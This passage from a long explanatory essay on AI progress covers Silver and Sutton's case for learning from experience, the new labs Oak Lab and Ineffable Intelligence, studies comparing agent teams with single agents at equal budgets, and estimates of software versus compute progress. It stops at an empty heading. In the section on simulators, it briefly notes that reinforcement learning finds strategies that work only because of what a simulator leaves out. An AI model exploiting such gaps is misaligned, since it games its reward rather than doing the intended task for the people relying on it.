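Silver and Sutton acknowledge that most work is open-ended and lacks precise rewards. They concede that the RL agents of the AlphaZero period never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that this is one reason the field turned to human data. They expect better results now because agents can operate ordinary computers and RL has started to work on open-ended reasoning. Those are reasonable grounds for optimism, but the results from AlphaZero and AlphaProof don't show whether an agent would learn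 to run a hospital or choose a research topic in the same way.

### Rewards that are slow and noisy

The problem is much harder for the health assistant than for AlphaProof, which could learn from each attempt as soon as the checker had finished. Suppose a person's sleep varies by about an hour from night to night, and a piece of advice adds ten minutes on average. Under a common statistical rule of thumb, detecting that effect reliably would take about 16 × (60/10)² = 576 nights with the advice and another 576 without it. That is more than three years to test one piece of advice on one person.

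An assistant with a million users could collect those 1,152 nights in a single night, and could match AlphaProof's 100 million attempts in just over three months. It would learn about the average user, which is less than Silver and Sutton promise, but a good average is a much better starting point for advising an individual. Extra users help less where each trial is slow and expensive, as in drug development. Silver and Sutton say such delays could slow AI self-improvement, which they count as a safety benefit. The delays are also a reason to doubt that experience will bring quick gains in medicine.

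### Language models already do some of this

One objection is that frontier models already learn by RL, so the era of experience only describes what the big laboratories are already doing. Silver and Sutton partly agree. They cite DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model from DeepSeek, as a sign that the change had begun. They also define RL broadly enough to include an agent that adapts within its context without changing its weights. By that definition, a coding model that sees a test fail and tries a different fix is learning from experience, at least until the session ends.

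The disagreement with the large laboratories is narrower than the talk of eras suggests. The two sides disagree about whether agents need long streams of experience in which learning persists, and about how much human data agents should start from.

There is a strong practical argument for doing plenty of pretraining before RL. RL can reinforce only what an agent actually does, and an untrained agent may never do the right thing. In a task with 20 steps, one correct option out of 10 at each step, and a reward only at the end, an agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 3,000 years. A pretrained model that picks correctly 80 percent of the time at each step succeeds in about 1.2 percent of attempts, so a few hundred rollouts will probably include several successes for RL to reinforce. Smaller rewards along the way, or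 bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations, can help an untrained agent, but pretraining solves most of the problem before RL begins.

Self-play avoids this difficulty because the opponent is equally weak. Even when two beginners play Go at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game. A theorem does not become easier to prove because the program is a beginner, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is consistent with that approach, since it describes a small amount of human data supporting a large amount of autonomous learning.

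### Sutton's "big world"

Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the two, summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. Sutton thinks large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual and only recent AI has made the adjective necessary.

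An agent may need to keep learning even in a world that never changes. If a delivery robot has only enough memory for the street plan of one district, it does best to keep replacing the plan as it crosses the city, even though the streets stay the same. A critic could answer that the robot just needs more memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) tries to answer this objection by making the agent part of its environment, with both running as programs inside one formal computer. The agent is then always smaller than the world that contains it, however large the agent is. The paper proves that such an agent is in the same position as one facing a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

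The proof does not establish how much a fixed model loses in practice. A model retrained every few months may fall only slightly behind on many kinds of work but far behind on others, such as work inside a company whose projects change each week. The hypothesis is also compatible with building large models. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) lists two properties that a test environment for the hypothesis should have: the best agent of limited size never stops learning, and making an agent larger never brings diminishing returns. In such a world, a developer would want a very large model that also keeps learning.

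In Sutton's design for such an agent, presented in a talk called *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns all the time. The agent also builds its own abstractions. It picks out a feature of its experience, such as standing in a doorway, and sets itself the subtask of making that feature occur. It learns a skill for doing so, learns to predict where it will end up after using the skill, and treats the skill as a single step when planning. It can then plan a route through a building from doorway to doorway, while a simpler agent would have to plan every movement of its wheels.

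Each weight in the design also has its own step size, or learning rate, which the agent learns for itself. Oak Lab's early research is about these step sizes. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which criticises stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network, for attributing each error to all the parameters and so learning noise along with the real pattern. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight the same way, and lowers it when they cancel out, as they tend to do with noise. The lab reports that NetworkIDBD, a version for neural networks, learned the real pattern in tests where noise prevented the standard method from doing so. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one component, and Oak Lab is very far from demonstrating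 the whole agent.

The lab's plan to learn from each moment as it arrives, without storing it, has some independent support. Many RL systems keep past interactions in a replay buffer and sample from it later, which takes space and delays learning. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), from the University of Alberta, where Sutton has long taught, studies an alternative called an eligibility trace. The trace is a fading record of how much each parameter contributed to recent predictions, so when a prediction turns out wrong, the agent can correct all the responsible parameters at once. The paper shows that adaptive step sizes for individual parameters have to go inside the trace for the method to match one that looks ahead to later rewards. In most of the test environments, the resulting algorithms did at least as well as PPO,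 a widely used method that stores recent data. Those environments are much simpler than the tasks people give frontier models.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. At that rate, 20 years of continuous learning would take 3.5 megawatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in about two minutes. If Oak Lab succeeded, experience would substitute for vast amounts of computation. But a company that owned the data centre could use its power to run five million such agents, or try to build a much larger agent, and Sutton's own "Bitter Lesson" suggests that some company would do one or the other.

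### Silver's superlearner

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is taking the opposite approach to hardware. It raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by its lawyers, Cooley. Ineffable and Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Ineffable would deploy one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips or the price, but it explains that they are needed because a system that learns from experience has to generate data, evaluate it and train on it at the same time.

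AlphaProof's 100 million attempts provide a scale for estimating how much compute learning from experience might take. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, generated 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each and trained on all of them, it would use about 8N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. The total would be 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of that model's pretraining compute. Long agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each would raise the share to 40 percent, not counting the compute needed to simulate the agent's environment.

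Ineffable wants to build what it calls a superlearner, a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, beginning with basic motor skills. Huang and Lin describe a system with no pretraining and no imitation, learning "in a world built to teach it". This proposal is much more radical than the paper Silver wrote with Sutton, and the exploration problem affects it most. Such a world could help by starting with easy tasks and making them gradually harder. But its designers would have to decide what the world contains and what counts as easy, which brings human knowledge back in through the environment.

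The company also expects the superlearner to rediscover language. To do so, it would presumably need other agents to talk to, and they might arrive at a language that no human understands. Somebody would then have to connect that language to ours before people could use the superlearner's discoveries in, for example, medicine.

*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted in June that Ineffable had no product. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that its recruits included three people who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. As of late 2026, the company does not appear to have published any research results, so investors are mostly betting on Silver's record at DeepMind.

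### Simulated worlds and synthetic data

Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital. If "a world built to teach it" means a simulation, Silver's company will depend on computer-generated data. Sutton and Silver, who wrote a paper together, now appear to hold opposite views on such data.

They disagree less about mathematics than this suggests. AlphaProof generated nearly all of the proofs it learned from, and Sutton co-wrote a paper that praised it. The important difference is whether something outside the learner responds to each attempt. When one model copies another's text, it can copy the mistakes too because nothing checks them, whereas AlphaProof's proving system rejected every invalid proof.

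A simulator gives that kind of response, but only according to the rules someone programmed into it. Those rules are complete for chess, but a simulated factory leaves out details such as a worn gear or oil on the floor, and RL is known for finding strategies that work only because of what a simulator omits. Under the big world hypothesis, every simulator of the real world has this problem, however much computing power it gets. In 2025 both men were more accepting of simulators. One of their examples was an agent that searches for stronger materials and takes part of its reward from a materials simulator.

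Sutton's objection seems right for most work that involves people or messy physical surroundings. Silver's approach is much more plausible in mathematics and parts of software, where a computer can check the result exactly. In the natural sciences, its plausibility depends on whether a field's simulators are accurate enough for a promising result to be worth testing in a laboratory.

### Sutskever and LeCun

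Ilya Sutskever claims that an age of research has replaced the age of scaling, because he thinks new ideas now limit progress more than computation does. This is often taken as support for learning from experience, but the missing idea could be either a better way of learning from experience or a way of getting more from existing text. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Sutskever founded his company, Safe Superintelligence, to explore approaches beyond large language models. He expects this research to use "big computers", so he is not predicting that demand for chips will fall.

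According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation, considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces and thinks OpenAI has become too commercial to do the fundamental research required. His view carries some weight because he has seen what large-scale RL before release can do and still thinks it is not enough.

Yann LeCun is developing world models with $1 billion in backing, according to The Next Web. The article groups him with Sutton and Silver as people who think machines should learn from experience, as a child does. All three want systems that predict the consequences of actions, but LeCun has long argued that a system should learn mostly by predicting what it observes, with RL playing only a small part. Much of that learning can come from video of events the system had no part in, so his approach is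 closer to pretraining on a different kind of data than to Silver and Sutton's agents, which learn by acting.

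## The case for collaboration among AI systems

Some researchers expect the next large gains to come from many AI systems working with one another and with people. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They reject the familiar idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it leaves humanity behind.

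That future would need an enormous amount of inference compute. If a trillion agents each ran a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at ten tokens a second, they would use as much computation every ten seconds as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

The essay relies on an analogy with human history and an empirical claim about today's reasoning models, either of which could be right without the other.

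### The historical analogy

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

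The essay concludes that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and the essay proposes similar roles for AI systems, including systems that audit other systems. An agent with a hard problem could also copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

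Primates are a poor example because the social brain hypothesis, which the essay cites, holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, and a larger brain improves the individual. Language and writing are much better examples, but people had no alternative to organising, since they couldn't enlarge a person's brain or give him centuries to think. An AI developer can train a bigger model or let it reason for longer. The history therefore doesn't show whether a developer gets more for its money by organising models or by improving each one.

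Human groups also combine people with different experience, but ten copies of one model start with identical parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. The essay points out that language models are trained on the accumulated results of human cooperation, so a supporter of larger training runs can answer that pretraining has already put much of the benefit of that cooperation into a single model.

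### Debate inside one model

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the empirical claim that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems because they simulate a debate among several points of view, not simply because they think for longer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are among the paper's co-authors.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built from the same base models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the reasoning: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than the corresponding chat model's to contain questions and answers, 21.3 points more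 likely to contain a change of perspective, and 19.1 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. For QwQ-32B, the differences ranged from 29 to 46 points.

The researchers tested the judge, Gemini, on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close. This shows that Gemini can tell people apart in a transcript, but not that a model's reasoning contains anything like separate speakers.

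Next, Kim, Lai and colleagues changed the behaviour directly using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of components that people can often interpret. They chose a component linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model then attempted 1,024 puzzles such as "combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32". Its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Suppressing the component lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

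Conversation may not explain this large effect. Strengthening a random conversational component improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise component also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. Perhaps "Oh!" helps because it makes the model stop and check, which it could do without an imaginary partner.

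In a further experiment, the researchers used RL to train a base model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and the model questioned itself and raised conflicting ideas more often. Other copies first learned from worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of RL, the dialogue group reached 38 percent and the monologue group 28 percent. The model trained without worked solutions eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so in this case dialogue mostly made learning faster. With a small Llama model the gap lasted longer, and after 150 steps the dialogue group was at 40 percent and the monologue group at 18 percent.

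Every "voice" in the study came from the same parameters and could read everything the others had written, so the results don't test cooperation between separate models. If anything, they suggest that RL can teach one model to do some of what a debating team does, which would make the team less necessary. The study is also a good example of learning from experience.

### Teams compared with single agents

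Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested actual teams. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them;
- centralised: a lead agent assigns the work and checks it;
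- decentralised: the agents debate with one another;
- hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and the other agents can also exchange messages.

The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
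| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3 percent.

The financial task is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines what they find. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

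Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. Their results include exceptions, such as office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 percent. The statistical evidence for the rule is also considerably weaker when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. If the rule is roughly right, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, though people may then give teams harder tasks.

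### How errors spread

The same study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of each run, not how often teams failed. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent teams were also an unusually weak kind of team, because they had no vote or other way of comparing answers.

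Agents can also talk one another into mistakes. In an experiment in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of a small Llama model debated difficult exam questions. All five agreed on a wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time after debating, compared with 2.4 percent when they answered separately.

A simple model from the same paper shows why debate can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right, the change in one round is

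(1 − p)a − pb

which is zero when p = a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy moves towards 75 percent from either side. Agents that start at 60 percent improve to 66 percent in one round, while agents that start at 85 percent fall to 81. Real agents are presumably more likely to change their minds when most of the others disagree, and the model ignores this.

### What large teams cost

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigns searches to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed using slow, sequential searches.

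According to the analyst firm Constellation Research, Anthropic's agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic says that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

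Teams of coding agents show a similar trade-off. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat single agents on long software projects but cost three to seven times as much. With careful design, a team of 17 agents running a mix of models came within 1.4 points of a strong five-agent team at 70 percent lower cost.

Adding agents eventually makes each one less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with around eight. Beyond that, coordination took up a growing share of the budget.

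### The equal-budget test

If a team of ten beats a single agent, the fair follow-up is to give the single agent ten times the tokens. It can use them to reason for longer, or to make ten separate attempts and choose among the answers. Write p₁ for the single agent's success rate on the normal budget, p₁₀ for its rate on ten times the budget, and p_team for the team's rate. Then

p_team − p₁ = (p₁₀ − p₁) + (p_team − p₁₀)

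The first bracket is the gain from inference compute. Only the second is evidence for collaboration.

Suppose an agent solves a problem 20 percent of the time, and a program can check whether a solution is correct. At least one of ten independent attempts would then succeed 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A ten-agent team that succeeded 85 percent of the time would have over four times the success rate of one agent, but would still do worse than ten agents working independently.

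A factor of ten may also be too small, because agents in a debate have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that K agents debating for T rounds use as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If the question and answer are equally long, r is 0.5, and ten agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 65 separate attempts.

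*PACE* applies this kind of accounting to nine published studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, a simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, and a debate among the five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time. The extra attempts added 7.6 points and the debate took away 3.1, for a net gain of 4.5. The debate also used more tokens than the vote.

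In studies that compared teams with both one attempt and several attempts by a single agent, teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the agent could make several attempts. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated attempts or matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably makes teams look worse than the whole literature would.

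Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts. Debate was the most consistently strong kind of team, and its average accuracy compares with the single agent's as follows:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Debate |
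|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

The result for 100 tokens means little, because the models had almost no room to reason. Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is a set of messages written from C, then

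I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. But the theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees, which real models do not.

The single agent barely improved after 1,000 tokens, while debate kept improving and had nearly matched it by 10,000. Teams of agents may therefore be more useful when the token budget is too large for one agent to use well. A later section discusses how far longer reasoning keeps improving results.

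Other results are mixed. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With equal numbers of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher (two tasks out of 134), which could easily be chance. With two to three times the compute, the team only tied.

The best evidence for collaboration comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which compared a team of ten agents with the best result from ten independent agents on 12 long tasks, giving every agent 12 hours. Although the independent agents had the advantage of always having their best result selected, teams still improved on it, mostly on tasks where more independent attempts had stopped helping. On one task, classifying the points in a network, twenty teams of five did no better than independent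 agents, but both teams of fifty scored 100. On a problem about gravity measurements, however, a team of 100 did much worse than smaller teams. The comparison matches the number of agents and hours but not necessarily the number of tokens, and it does not include one agent working for 120 hours.

The budgets in "Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" were probably unequal too, although Kim, Gu and colleagues describe them as matched. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. That extra compute may account for some of the teams' 80.8 percent gain in financial analysis, and it makes their losses in Minecraft look even worse.

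### What longer reasoning cannot replace

Supporters of collaboration reply that dividing the work and checking it independently are different from thinking for longer. A single agent has to keep everything in one context and may lose track of what matters as that context fills up. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words in the context with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30 percent of the words replaced, but a team that worked through the problem in steps did clearly better with 70 percent replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

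Dividing the evidence among agents can also lower accuracy. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence needed to choose among four options. After debating, they were right 18.2 percent of the time. Voting without debate on a similar budget scored 1.0 percent, so communication may have helped, but both scores were below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. One agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5 percent with about a thirtieth of the tokens. The experiment used a small model, and stronger ones may share information better. Still, dividing the evidence makes sense only when there is too much for one agent to handle or when one agent would take too long to collect it.

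The argument for independent checking is that an agent rereading its own work brings the same assumptions to it, while a second agent may not. Kim, Gu and colleagues found some support for this. Single agents left out information they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 percent of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3 percent.

The most reliable checks are external, such as software tests or a proof checker. In the simple model of debate, a perfect check stops right answers from becoming wrong, so b falls to zero and accuracy can approach 100 percent. But a single agent can run the same tests on its own work, so a fair comparison has to give the tests to both the single agent and the debating group.

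A second agent should be most useful when its mistakes differ from the first agent's, which is a reason to combine different models. So far the results are disappointing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired a Llama model with a Qwen model, and the models' errors overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that on web research, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

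These experiments leave out the accumulation of knowledge over generations, which may be the most important part of the historical analogy. The teams started each task with the same parameters, and their members learned nothing lasting from one another. Copies of a model that pooled what they learned would be much closer to a human culture, but they would first have to be able to keep learning after release.

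## How much of past progress came from compute

Since 2012, developers have trained language models with far more compute while also improving training methods and data, so supporters of larger runs and supporters of other methods can both cite the same progress as evidence. If most past gains came from compute, progress should slow when training runs stop growing, whereas much of it could continue on existing chips if the gains came from better methods or data.

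### Effective compute

Researchers usually compare how much training compute developers needed in different years to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, they call that threefold software progress, which covers better algorithms, data and training methods. They credit the rest of the improvement to larger runs.

Effective compute combines training compute and software progress in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain from software. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP one year and another with 5 × 10²⁴ the next, using new methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The second run has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times the first. Because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, it makes sense to divide the credit on a log scale. Compute then accounts for log 5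 / log 15, or 59 percent, of the increase, and software accounts for 41 percent.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Nobody had trained the older designs at modern scale, so the researchers had to infer how they would have performed. They took the Chinchilla formula and let each year of progress act like extra parameters and extra data:

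N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress fitted to the data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

The fitted answer was also close to 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14, which implies a software gain of about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the estimate as a 22,000-fold gain from software, against 10-million-fold growth in compute. Compute therefore still contributed more, accounting for about 62 percent of the combined gain on a log scale.

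The threefold figure covers only pretraining and assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Laboratories with large budgets often have better methods too, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in a statistical model. Anson Ho discusses this objection to his own work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

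### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Text prediction is a narrow measure of ability, but benchmarks have their own problem, which is that models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

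score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a number that depends on how much the difficulty of its questions varies. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Estimating software progress requires knowing how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. One paper estimated this from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama, and its result for software progress depends heavily on those 12. For example, suppose capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by 0.6 points in a year. If tenfold compute also adds 0.6 points, software progress is tenfold a year. If it adds only 0.3 points, the same rise implies hundredfold progress. The paper's main estimate was sixfold a year, with intervals for different model families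 ranging from twofold to 50-fold.

Aaron Scher used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. For each of several capability levels, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that level fell each year. The median across levels was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, rounded to 60.

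| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with newer data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, judged by benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's personal guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

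Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. A follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is possible. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage. The main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper also excluded models known to come from distillation, while Scher included them because followers do use distillation.

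His method can also overstate progress when the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than necessary. At one level it gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, because xAI's Grok-3 reached that level first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less estimated compute. A week of new discoveries can't explain that gap. When a reader objected, Scher reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so a couple of unusual models don't explain the whole result.

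Some of the gain in training efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to running the model. Scher checked his trend against two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later model used a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on the tests, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens before answering.

The share of progress attributed to compute also depends on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in image recognition research. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so software seems to have added little, but it might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case software seems to account for nearly all the progress.

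*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures: threefold from the 2024 paper, about fourfold from Amodei, and threefold from the falling price of running open models. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the first concerns text prediction, the second is a chief executive's guess, and the third concerns inference.

Even the lower estimates of software progress imply that larger final runs played a smaller part after GPT-4. Most of the best models of the following two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over that time, threefold software progress a year would add a factor of 16, so compute would account for at most 29 percent of the gains. At tenfold a year, it would account for at most 16 percent. But these calculations treat software progress as separate from compute, despite good evidence that the two are linked.

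### Gains that grow with the size of the run

An innovation can save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Suppose the reducible part of a model's loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.08) under an old design and as C^(−0.10) under a new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The ratio between the two grows as C^0.25, so a run 10,000 times larger gets ten times the saving. If training runs grew every year, someone comparing the two designs at each year's scale would record steady software progress even if nobody had invented anything since.

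Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They began with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. They then compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

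A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the gap widened. At a lower loss the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. Changes made to the Transformer since 2017 showed almost no such growth. Extending the curves to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gave

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

where 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7 the gain from dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did, and 2.6 the gain from everything else they counted. The first two both grow with scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a log scale. The total works out at 2.1-fold a year.

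The 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the slope would therefore change the estimate of 352 a lot. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. The study also leaves out RL and anything invented after 2023. Ho points out that models improved recently without much growth in training compute, which this mechanism cannot explain.

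The study may also understate the effect. It treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites one paper that found a 7-fold gain and another that found a 20-fold gain, both of which kept growing with compute. Forethought also used an earlier version of the Gundlach results to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that slower progress would have come from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

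The answer also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers if the gain over them is a constant twofold.

### Two ways to divide the same gain

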